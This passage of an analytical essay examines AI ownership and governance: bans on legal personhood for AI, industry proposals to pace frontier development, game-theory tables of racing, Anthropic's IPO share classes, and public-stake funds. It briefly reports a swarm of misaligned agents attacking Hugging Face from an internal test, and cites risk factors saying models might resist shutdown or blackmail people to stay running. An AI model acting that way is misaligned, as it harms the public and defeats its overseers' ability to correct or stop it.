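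Several American states have gone the opposite way. Idaho in 2022 and Utah in 2024 passed laws against recognising AI, animals or natural features such as rivers as legal persons. A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would also stop AI systems from owning property or serving as company officers. A state with such a ban can still try to attract AI business. CNA lists Utah among the states that have set up legal frameworks for firms to experiment with AI.

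The case for these bans is mainly about responsibility. Mark Brakel works for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns for tighter control of AI. In *Should AIs be people too?*, Brakel (2026) warns that a company could create an AI entity, let it take risks the company would not take itself, and allow it to fail when things go wrong. Supporters of personhood argue that an AI with its own assets could pay for harm that no human intended. Both arguments depend on how much capital or insurance the law requires, because an AI can pay only if it has enough money.

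Brakel also distinguishes a thin kind of personhood, which covers property, contracts and lawsuits, from a thick kind that includes free speech and the vote. Thick personhood for AI systems raises a problem that personhood for companies and rivers does not, because a developer can copy an AI system millions of times. If each copy had a vote, whoever controlled the copying could win elections. Among humans, a developer whose agents stayed loyal would benefit most, so even people who trust agents would have reason to oppose giving them the vote.

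A ban can attract support from both owners and non-owners because each group gains something. Owners keep their title and everything their agents earn, and non-owners keep a human or a company to sue. Owners would lose the chance to use an AI entity to limit their liability, but ordinary subsidiaries already give them much of that protection. A ban does not change how the two groups divide the money.

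Voters seem to favour this approach. In a June 2026 poll by the news outlet Center Square and the pollster Noble Predictive Insights, which Brakel cites, 77% of registered voters said that AI should always be treated as a tool under human control, while 11% said that advanced systems should eventually be eligible for legal rights or personhood. The gap is too large for small changes in wording to explain, but few respondents can have thought much about contract rights for agents, and the question grouped these with every other kind of right.

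The question also did not separate human control from private ownership. A tool's earnings belong to whoever owns it. A voter who wants AI to remain a tool might still want the state to own it or to tax its owners heavily.

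## Owners who ask for a slower pace

Some owners of AI agents also want tighter human control, even over themselves. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a promise to restrain itself unilaterally, then spent much of the year asking for rules that would apply to all developers at once.

### From a promise to a proposal

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for developing dangerous models, used to include a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped the promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic argued that a firm struggles to keep safety commitments that do not bind its competitors, and that if it stopped, somebody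 else would lead the race. The newsletter's writer finds this coherent but adds that participants in every arms race have used the same argument.

In June Anthropic published *When AI builds itself*, an essay on recursive self-improvement, which means AI that designs and builds its own successor. The essay raised the possibility of a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause alone just over three months earlier.

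Employees wanted something similar. By 28 July, 1,134 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a public statement called *Pacing the Frontier*, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of that day's list made by the GitHub user akrolsmir (*Pacing the Frontier*, 2026). AI companies usually pay staff partly in shares, so many of the signatories were probably small owners. Almost a quarter of them withheld their names, which suggests that some expected trouble at work.

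Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, used the statement's title in his own essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026. He gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it now helps to build the next generation of AI. The attack on Hugging Face had also shown him what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could use a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, to take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

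Amodei thought that an extra year or two of alignment work before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, but he did not ask for a halt. He thought the 2023 calls for a pause made little sense because the models of that time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about dangerous behaviour.

Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's plan has three steps. First, every frontier developer would give outside evaluators, such as the nonprofit METR, the same access as employees. Anthropic committed to this immediately and offered evaluators desks, badges and laptops, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Says AI Industry Needs to Slow Down* (2026). Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, possibly with a government waiver from antitrust law. Third, democratic governments would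 try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Because laws take time, Amodei wanted companies to start setting standards voluntarily, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

### The answers

Sam Altman agreed the same day that the industry needed "to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators, according to Financial Express' *We must slow the pace* (2026). Elon Musk, who runs the developer xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would reduce misuse by customers, but it would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which came from an internal test.

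Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. But Mark Zuckerberg implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, ETV Bharat reported on 15 September. None of the four accepted the whole plan. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Altman explicitly endorsed pacing, while Musk's short reply backed no specific policy.

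President Trump refused, responding to the essay with "Whoever wins AI wins". On 26 September, the day after the US announced an AI-incident channel with China, he said the US was "not going to be putting on brakes". Three days later he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, according to another Associated Press report, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. These measures overlap with Amodei's first step, but they do not limit how fast anyone builds. The accord is also voluntary and cannot be enforced in court.

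### Two versions of the race

Who pays for accidents partly determines whether a developer would slow down if it were sure that its rivals would. Suppose two firms can each slow down or race. Each earns 5 if both slow down. A firm that races alone takes the market and earns 7, while the other earns nothing. If both race, competition leaves each with 4. Racing also causes accidents, which cost an average of 3 for each firm that races.

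In the table below, firms pay for their own accidents. All the numbers are invented, and the row firm's payoff again comes first.

| Firms pay for their accidents | Slow | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5, 5 | 0, 4 |
| Race | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If its rival slows, a firm gets 5 by slowing and 4 by racing. If its rival races, it gets 0 by slowing and 1 by racing. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each firm will slow if it is confident enough that the other will. If p is the probability that the rival slows, slowing brings 5p on average and racing brings 4p + (1 − p), so slowing is better when p is more than one half.

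If other people bear the cost of the accidents, the racing firms keep those 3 units.

| Others pay for the accidents | Slow | Race |
|---|---|---|
| Slow | 5, 5 | 0, 7 |
| Race | 7, 0 | 4, 4 |

Racing is now better for each firm whatever its rival does, since 7 is more than 5 and 4 is more than 0. This is a prisoner's dilemma like the one in Salib and Goldstein's model, but between two owners. Both firms race and earn 8 in total, while strangers suffer 6 units of damage.

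Knowing what the rival will do is enough to solve the assurance game, but solving the prisoner's dilemma requires somebody to make racing less profitable. A penalty between 2 and 4 units would turn the prisoner's dilemma into an assurance game. With a larger penalty, firms would slow down even if their rivals didn't. Liability has the same effect. A firm that had to pay for more than two-thirds of the damage it caused would be willing to slow down if its rival did.

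A firm's beliefs about danger also affect whether it slows down. If it expected to lose 5 units from its own accidents instead of 3, it would slow down whatever its rival did. Amodei has said that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely, as a firm with that belief should.

### Which version fits

We cannot tell which game firms are playing from their promises to slow down if their rivals do. A firm in the assurance game would mean such a promise, but a firm in the prisoner's dilemma could also make it and lose nothing, because the condition is never met. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* makes this complaint about Anthropic's June proposal. February's policy change also fits both games, since a firm that expects its rivals to race should race in either.

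Zvi Mowshowitz suggests a better test in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, where he wants Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. Amodei has called a pause infeasible and undesirable. If authoritarian states joined, he could no longer object that they might build powerful AI first, but his other reasons, that AI has great benefits and can be built safely, would still apply.

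Embedded evaluators make most sense in the assurance game, because they let firms check that their rivals are slowing. Anthropic and OpenAI have both begun to admit them. METR worked inside Anthropic from 12 August, a month before the essay, until 29 October. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that Anthropic's own use of AI probably caused around 80% of the speed-up. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Mowshowitz thinks that neither developer has delivered the full access it promised, partly because both want to protect their intellectual property. That is an ordinary commercial reason, but limiting access makes it harder for rivals to verify a slowdown.

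Anthropic went further on 30 November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). The company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, from November to January. Amodei wanted time to improve alignment and to protect the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves) from theft. Anthropic also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, and was moving more than 100 others, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026). For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research aimed at making later models more capable.

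Neither table predicts that a firm will slow down while its rivals race. Google kept going even though Hassabis had supported Amodei. It released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Releases depend on training that began months earlier, so they are weak evidence about the pace of research today. Anthropic's delay probably reflects some concern about safety, but it also benefits Anthropic, which would lose part of its lead if a model were stolen. The delay also may not slow Anthropic much. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, yet Anthropic released three models between the September essay and the November one.

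Amodei wants the law to require a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic has accepted 14 days on its own. The gap suggests that Anthropic would wait considerably longer if its rivals had to do the same, as in the assurance game. But Amodei wants a law rather than a set of promises, and a firm needs a law if it thinks its rivals are in the prisoner's dilemma. They may be, since their payoffs need not match Anthropic's.

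OpenAI's statement of the same day fits the assurance game in form. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked every frontier developer to commit to the same. They set no threshold or timeline and named nobody to enforce the commitment. OpenAI gave up more with its pauses after the July attack, though it made them under public pressure.

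Investors did not seem to mind Anthropic's delay. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Index funds had to buy the stock that day, so it is impossible to say how much of the rise came from the essay. Shareholders in Salesforce, Adobe and Workday lost money when those stocks fell after Amodei wrote that Anthropic was replacing outside software with its own, Mynavi News reports.

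### What Anthropic told investors

On 26 October, between the two essays, Anthropic filed its prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026) reads it closely in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* and concludes that Anthropic will admit evaluators but will not take the other steps on its own. He also finds that the core business plan is to "close the loop" by using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it does not. Amodei has called full self-improvement, without any human involvement, dangerous for any company. Anthropic's plan is consistent with that warning only if humans keep a real role in the process.

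Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that Anthropic also warned investors that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less restrained rivals. This is the bottom-left payoff in the race, where the firm that slows alone falls behind. But the filing also disclosed that Anthropic had recently delayed pretraining by more than a month, so the company had already slowed slightly on its own.

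When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, Amodei pledged, without any such condition, that the company would take as long as necessary to be confident that its systems were safe and would remain under human control. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote in a message that Hindustan Times published.

The prospectus is the better guide to what Anthropic has done, because false statements in it can lead to lawsuits. It is less reliable as a forecast. Companies list every risk they can think of because disclosure limits their liability, as the law professor John Coffee explains in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?*. Anthropic could keep its listing-day pledge and still match its rivals' pace, because it decides for itself when it is confident enough.

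Shareholders, at least, would struggle to make Anthropic move faster. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the company must balance shareholders' financial interests against those of people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit. A shareholder who sued over a safety delay would therefore have a weak case. Outside investors also can't take over, because the founders hold a majority of the ordinary votes and the trust has power over the board.

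Suppliers and customers could put more pressure on Anthropic. Since late 2025 the company has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, which it must pay however its business does. Mowshowitz gives its third-quarter revenue as $16.8 billion, and at that rate the commitments equal about six years of sales. More than 80% of the previous quarter's revenue came from models less than six months old, according to Yeni Şafak, so a long delay would leave the company paying for computers with income from ageing models. The founders' votes cannot cancel these bills, so having to pay them during a delay would be the hardest test of the pledge.

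### Rules that suit the largest firms

Many critics think owners ask for rules to keep competitors out. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video startup, argues that rules for frontier developers would let the companies with the most lawyers write them and then shut others out. He adds that Amodei says a great deal about aligning AI but never discusses aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Tech Trenches critic argues that a company that has just raised $81 billion can afford government tests, embedded evaluators and a long wait, while a challenger would face the same costs with far less money.

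Owners could also profit from a joint slowdown that did not improve safety. The price of processing text with AI has fallen by 97% since the end of 2024, according to Morningstar figures that Yeni Şafak cites. If developers agreed to release models less often, they could sell each one for longer and spend less on training the next. Part of the 5 units that each firm earns when both slow might then come from customers paying more for older models.

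US antitrust law generally forbids competitors to make such agreements, because a safety pact can look like a cartel from outside. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, warns that the law might prevent the coordinated pause Anthropic raised in June. Earlier, Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argued that fear of antitrust cases may deter developers even from cooperation that clearly benefits the public, such as joint safety testing. A waiver could solve this problem, but it would also remove a protection that non-owners have against owners. Non-owners would need some assurance in return, for instance that the waiver covered safety standards and never prices.

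Amodei answers the charge by saying that strict rules should apply only at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly argued for lighter rules for smaller companies. Such rules would protect small firms that stay small, but not a challenger about to catch up.

His proposed waiting period answers the charge better, because it would burden the leaders most. Epoch AI estimates that open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months. If a leader had to wait 90 days before using its newest model to build the next, followers could use that time to close much of the gap. A company that only wanted to entrench itself would hardly propose this, unless the wait also bound the followers. Whether it would bind them depends on how the law defines "near the frontier". The fixed costs of tests and audits do favour large firms, and public funding to cover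 those costs would help challengers.

Anthropic's lobbying gives critics a stronger argument than the essays do. In October, Politico reported on a draft bill that the company had been promoting in Congress. Only the Commerce Department could have asked a judge to halt a model, and only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The bill would also have overridden state rules on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting. Critics said it would have overridden parts of the California law that Anthropic had endorsed in 2025.

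Anthropic promised within days to revise the language on state rules. Six weeks after the leak, Amodei wrote that federal law should be a minimum, that most areas should stay open to stricter state laws, and that obeying safety rules should not shield a company from paying for harm it causes through carelessness. Those terms would be much better for non-owners than the draft. But Amodei named no bill or sponsor for the waiting period, so there was no text for Congress to vote on or Anthropic to defend.

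## Anthropic's share sale and proposals to give everyone a stake

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026, eleven days before Amodei published his second essay. Anybody with a brokerage account could then buy part of a company that makes some of the most capable AI agents. If owners and non-owners want different things from AI, one remedy is to turn non-owners into owners. How far the listing did this depends on who got the shares and what rights came with them.

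### Who got the shares

Anthropic's offering consisted of 980 million shares at $83 each. It raised $81.3 billion, the most of any stock market debut on record, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic Prices Record $81.3 Billion IPO at $83 a Share*. The offering valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026). Nearly all the money went to Anthropic for new shares. The seven founders sold the other 24 million shares, 3,378,378 each by Financial Express' count, and received about $280 million apiece. They kept about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Korea Times' *Anthropic tops SpaceX with record $2 trillion Nasdaq debut*.

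Anthropic allocated up to 20% of the offering to retail investors, the individuals who buy through ordinary brokers (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is at most 196 million shares, or $16.3 billion. The $1.5 trillion valuation counts about 18.1 billion shares, including employees' options and shares for future grants, according to Freedom Bunker's *Anthropic IPO Prices At $83, Raises A Record $107 Billion* (2026). The retail allocation is therefore at most about 1.1% of the company, or 1.5% of the 13.2 billion shares that already exist.

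AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC together bought more stock than all the retail buyers, investing $26 billion through a separate sale of non-voting shares. All seven make chips or sell computing, and Anthropic will pay some of them much more than they invested. It has committed to pay Google $114.5 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion for computing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*.

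Many other people became owners without deciding to, because index funds buy whatever their index contains. The Korea Times reports that one analytics firm expected these funds to buy up to 30% of the offered shares by the end of the year. At the offer price, 30% is about $24 billion, much of it from pensions and savings plans.

Investors in the share sale itself paid $83 a share. On the first day of trading, the shares opened at $111.50 and later traded at around $99, which left buyers in the sale up 19% and those who bought at the open down 11%. Anthropic does not expect to pay dividends in the foreseeable future, so for now its shareholders can profit only by selling their shares.

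### Five kinds of share

Anthropic's prospectus separates cash-flow rights from control rights more completely than OpenAI's structure does. It creates five classes of shares, and the public can buy only the first.

| Class | Holder | Claim on profits | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | Yes | One per share, at most 49.9% in total |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires it |
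| F (one share) | A company that the seven founders own | None | 50.1% |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | None | Elects four of the seven directors |
| E | Employees other than the founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |

Each founder has one vote on how to use the Class F share, so any four of them can control it (Protos, *Anthropic IPO Live*). If there is no majority, the share follows the split among Class A votes. Issuing more stock does not dilute it. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). If they do, their stake will fall from about 10% to about 2%, but they will still cast 50.1% of the votes.

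The founders also hold Class A shares, which give each of them another 1.6% of the vote. Together they have about 61%. Anthropic tells Class A buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026), which compares successive drafts of the prospectus, reports that the first confidential draft had no founder share and left control with the trust. The founders therefore took the extra votes while preparing to sell to the public. They may have wanted protection from investors who would push for speed. That protection would also suit non-owners, but the extra votes work equally well against investors who want more caution.

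The Class F share disappears 90 days after fewer than three founders remain, according to Lichtenberg, or about three years after, according to the Los Angeles Times. The board will then split into three groups with staggered three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so outside shareholders will still not be able to replace the whole board in one year.

### Who could stop a release

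The Long-Term Benefit Trust is the part of Anthropic's structure most like a representative of non-owners. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes five trustees with no financial interest in the company, who should balance the public's interests against those of shareholders. One seat is vacant. The current trustees are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke; and the physicist Christopher Stubbs.

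The trust cannot dismiss the chief executive itself, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains, but it could replace its four directors with people who would. Mowshowitz finds, however, that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. He also thinks the trustees look like a good governance body rather than an AI safety body, since none of them is primarily an expert on how AI systems fail.

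It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic's management could block the release of a dangerous model. According to *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit requirement to defer to the board on such a decision. OpenAI's rules are clearer. Its agreement with California's attorney general lets the OpenAI Foundation's safety committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the operating company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

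A board with clear control rights can still be forced to back down. On 17 November 2023, OpenAI's board used its undisputed power to dismiss Sam Altman. Employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Four days later, Altman was back and most of the directors who had voted against him were leaving. Many of the employees had been waiting for a share sale that the dismissal put at risk. A later review blamed a breakdown in trust rather than a dispute over safety, so the episode isn't evidence that investors overrode a safety decision. But it does show that people with cash-flow rights, if the company cannot run without them, can defeat people with control rights. Anthropic's trustees would face similar pressure, with thousands of newly wealthy employees and a constantly changing share price.

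### Warnings to people who can decline

Risk factors take up 93 of the 335 pages in Anthropic's IPO filing. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* describes several that an ordinary software company would not list. Advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Models might resist being shut down, or blackmail people to stay in operation. If Anthropic uses its models to build their successors, flaws could pass from one generation to the next and be hard to find.

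Anthropic publishes these warnings for people considering buying shares, who can decide that the risk is too great and keep their money. People who never buy a share face most of the same risks, but they can't decline them and have no prospect of a profit.

Anthropic also warns that it may not be able to insure itself adequately, because the damage from a catastrophe might exceed what any single insurer, or possibly the whole insurance industry, could cover. Because of limited liability, the victims would bear whatever the company's assets and insurance did not cover. Owners share the risk of extinction with everyone else, but they have less to fear from a disaster that ruins a region, an industry or a hospital system and leaves most shareholders unhurt.

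### The $15,000 line

Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion can release an agent that would make its owners $100 billion richer but cost each of the country's 300 million people $1,000 through ordinary economic harms such as lost work, fraud or higher prices. The total harm would be $300 billion, so the country as a whole would lose $200 billion.

Each dollar of shares gains 100 / 1,500, or 6.67 cents. A person breaks even with shares worth $1,000 / 0.0667 = $15,000.

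| Shares held | Gain on shares | Cost of the release | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1,000 | −$1,000 |
| $5,000 | $333 | $1,000 | −$667 |
| $15,000 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| $150,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 | +$9,000 |
| $21 billion | $1.4 billion | $1,000 | +$1.4 billion |

The last row is roughly the position of one Anthropic founder. The $5,000 row shows what each person would own if all 300 million people owned the whole company equally. Each of them would lose $667, and all would object.

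With unequal holdings, some people gain. There are only enough shares for 100 million people, a third of the population, to hold the $15,000 each needs to break even, so a referendum of self-interested citizens would reject the release however the shares were distributed. A vote by shares could easily approve it. If people with more than $15,000 held 80% of the shares, 80% of the votes would favour a project that makes the country poorer. Spreading shares more widely helps little while votes are allocated by shares and most shares stay in large holdings.

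Barely a million people could have reached the threshold through the retail part of Anthropic's sale, even if each had bought exactly $15,000 of shares. Spread over the whole population, the retail part would have given each person $54 of shares and a gain of $3.62, compared with the $1,000.

Equal ownership would also lead people to accept releases that benefit the country overall. If the release earned $400 billion and still cost $300 billion, each equal owner would gain $333. If ownership were concentrated, most people would lose $1,000 each and oppose the release. With equal shares, each person gains or loses along with the country.

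A modest stake does not have this effect. Suppose a public fund owns a fraction f of the company and pays everyone an equal part of the gains. People then come out ahead only if

gain to all shareholders > total harm / f.

With a 10% fund, an ordinary person benefits only if the gain is more than ten times the harm. Private owners would still keep 90% of the gains, so the fund would barely restrain them. Making the company pay for the $300 billion of harm would stop the bad release, whoever owned the shares. But courts do not usually compensate workers who lose their jobs to an efficient competitor, and a stake can cover such losses.

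### Funds, clauses and accounts

In *Moore's Law for Everything* (2021), Altman made one of the best-known proposals to give everyone a stake, an American Equity Fund. Each year, companies above a certain size would pay the fund a tax of 2.5% of their market value, in shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land. Every adult citizen would receive an annual distribution of money and shares, which Altman estimated might come to about $13,500 a year for each of 250 million adults within a decade.

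At Anthropic's listing price, the tax would raise $37.5 billion a year, or $150 per adult. If people kept their shares, after ten years they would collectively own 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%, of the company. With that stake instead of 1%, an ordinary person in the example would gain from releases whose profits were more than about four and a half times their harm.

But many people would not keep their shares. In 1992 Russia gave nearly every citizen a voucher to exchange for shares in state firms. Many people needed cash and sold their vouchers cheaply, and ownership soon became concentrated. A fund that kept the shares and paid out only the income would avoid this, but whoever ran it would control a very large block of votes.

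Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a different method in *The Windfall Clause* (2020). An AI developer would promise, before it was rich, to give away part of any extraordinarily large profits. In their illustrative schedule, a firm gives nothing until its annual profit reaches 0.1% of world output, then 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1% of world output, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

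World output is roughly $120 trillion, so the first threshold is about $120 billion of annual profit. Anthropic earned $1 billion from operations in the second quarter of 2026, according to The Legal 500. Its profit would have to run at about thirty times that rate for a year before it owed anything. A firm that made a profit of $2 trillion in a year would owe about $171 billion, less than 9% of that profit and about $21 for each person on Earth.

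The clause is attractive because a firm that doubts it will ever be so rich should give up almost nothing by signing it. That argument has weakened as investors have come to pay for the chance of enormous profits. If that chance accounts for much of a $1.5 trillion valuation, a promise to give half of those profits away would noticeably lower the value of the shares.

The promise also has to stay in force until the money arrives, and OpenAI dropped its profit cap before then. A contract that an outsider can enforce is safer than a company's own rules, but the outsider would have to sue one of the most powerful firms in the world.

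Developers have since suggested that governments should share the gains from AI. In October 2025 Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* included national wealth funds with stakes in AI among its ideas for a period of very fast change. In April 2026 OpenAI's *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age* proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI-driven growth, but left open how to pay for it.

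Whether a fund transfers wealth depends on how it gets its shares. If it takes them as a tax, as Altman proposed, existing owners lose part of their holdings. If it buys them at the market price, taxpayers pay $500 each for a $500 stake, and owners get another large buyer for their stock. Companies lose nothing by endorsing a fund that buys its shares. Such a fund would still be useful as insurance, because AI shares would probably do well when AI pushed wages down. But to insure everyone fully against the loss in the example, the fund would need $15,000 of shares per person, or $4.5 trillion in total, which is three times what the company is worth.

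Saffron Huang and Sam Manning argue in *Here's How to Share AI's Future Wealth* (2025) that societies should spread capital and skills before AI concentrates wealth, because redistributing afterwards depends on the goodwill of whoever has become powerful. The United States took a small step in this direction in 2025 with a law that creates investment accounts for children and deposits $1,000 for each citizen born from 2025 to 2028. The money goes into funds that track American shares. If one AI developer made up 2% of such a fund, $20 of the child's deposit would be invested in that company.

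Anthropic put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5% of the company, into its own Public Benefit Fund, according to Lichtenberg. At the offer price they were worth about $70 billion, over four times the largest possible retail allocation, or $234 for each of 300 million people. But the fund owns the shares, so those people cannot sell them, and their benefit depends on how the fund spends the money.

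### What Alaskans defend

Alaska has been giving its whole population a stake in one industry's wealth for longer than anywhere else. Since 1976 it has put at least a quarter of its oil royalties into a permanent fund, which invests around the world. The fund has paid nearly every resident an equal annual dividend since 1982, often between $1,000 and $2,000.

Alaskans strongly defend the dividend. In 1999, 83% of voters rejected a plan to use some of the fund's earnings for the state budget. When Governor Bill Walker cut the 2016 payment by about half, he became very unpopular. He abandoned his campaign for re-election in 2018, and Mike Dunleavy won after promising a much larger dividend.

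These votes show attachment to a payment, not sympathy with the oil companies. In 2020 about 58% of Alaskan voters rejected higher taxes on the largest oil fields, but that result is harder to interpret because many Alaskans depend on the industry for work and the companies spent heavily against the measure. The dividend also gave voters little reason to support or oppose the measure, because the fund receives royalties, while the taxes would have gone to the state. Researchers also have no comparable group without the dividend, since all Alaskans became eligible at once.

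Randomized experiments provide cleaner evidence. Salib and Goldstein cite one from Israel, and Yotam Margalit and Moses Shayo describe another, which they ran in England, in *How Markets Shape Values and Political Preferences* (2021). They gave people money to invest over six weeks. Those who invested in shares moved to the right on economic policy and on questions such as personal responsibility and equality. Margalit and Shayo attribute this mainly to greater familiarity with markets and less distrust of them, rather than to the participants' financial interest.

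If the same happens with AI shares, a stake far too small to cover people's losses could still change their views. In the example, somebody with $54 of shares loses about $996 from the release but might still trust the company more than before. Giving $100 of shares to each of 300 million people would cost the owners $30 billion, or 2% of the company's value, and might reduce opposition to a release that takes ten times as much from the public. No experiment has tested this with shares in AI companies, and people who fear for their jobs may not respond as English investors choosing among ordinary stocks did.

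### Shareholders with a conscience

The $15,000 line assumes that people care only about their own money. Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales reject that assumption in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value* (2017), arguing that shareholders are ordinary people with ethical views and that companies should serve those views as well as shareholders' financial interests. Hart has since joined critics of AI companies in signing the MisAnthropic Statement.

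Many economists used to think that a company should simply make as much money as possible and let its shareholders give to good causes. Hart and Zingales argue that this works only if shareholders can undo the company's harm as cheaply as the company could have avoided it. Shareholders cannot call back an AI agent after its release. When they cannot undo the harm as cheaply, they may prefer to earn less, and Hart and Zingales propose letting them vote on company policy.

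Even slight concern for others can be enough to change a shareholder's vote. Somebody with $30,000 of shares gains $1,000 from the release, after the $1,000 cost, while everyone else loses $200 billion in total. That shareholder will vote against the release if they value a stranger's dollar at more than five-billionths of their own. A founder with $21 billion of shares gains $1.4 billion, so they would have to value a stranger's dollar at more than about 0.7 cents to vote against it. Small shareholders are therefore far more likely than founders to vote as non-owners would. The calculation assumes that people add up tiny losses across millions of strangers, which they often fail to do.

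Some real votes support Hart and Zingales. Rob Bauer, Tobias Ruof and Paul Smeets report in *Get Real!* (2021) that a Dutch pension fund let its members decide whether it should press companies harder on social and environmental goals, and about two-thirds voted in favour. Support was strong even among members who expected to earn less as a result. Most small investors never get such a vote, because a fund manager votes on their behalf. BlackRock, the largest fund manager, supported only about 4% of environmental and social proposals at company meetings in the year to June 2024.

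At Anthropic, outside shareholders' votes would matter only in unusual circumstances. If they all opposed a release, the founders would still outvote them 61% to 39%. Shareholders also vote only on directors and general proposals, and even a majority could elect just three of the seven directors. Outside votes would matter if the founders were deadlocked, because the Class F share would then follow the Class A vote, in which the founders hold about a fifth.

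Selling the shares in protest would achieve even less, since the buyer would probably care less about the harm than the seller did. Hart and Zingales worry about a related problem with takeovers. A bidder who plans to ignore ethics can offer a higher price, and each small shareholder accepts because one refusal would not stop the deal. Founder control prevents this at Anthropic, but it leaves ethical decisions to seven people instead of millions of shareholders. Those seven have given up some profit for safety but also have the most to gain from a release.

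The trustees are closer to non-owners because they hold no shares, so each would lose $1,000 from the release like everybody else. They could act on that independence only by changing directors, and only if they learned of the harm in time.

A larger stake would not free a public fund from these limits. If the United States bought a tenth of Anthropic through such a fund and paid the proceeds to every citizen, the fund would hold Class A shares, and the founders could still outvote it.

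## Voters, industry money and the opponents of AI companies

Non-owners can still vote for politicians who would regulate AI companies. Non-owners are a majority almost everywhere, so they could win many of these fights if they acted together. But AI harms some of them now, may harm others in ten years, and will make a few of them richer.

### Why the people AI harms may not unite

Peter Park and Max Tegmark of MIT tried to explain this disunity with a mathematical model in *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (2023). The model describes a conflict between a "pro-human movement", which wants to limit AI to uses that help people in their work, and an "AI replacement movement", which wants no such limits.

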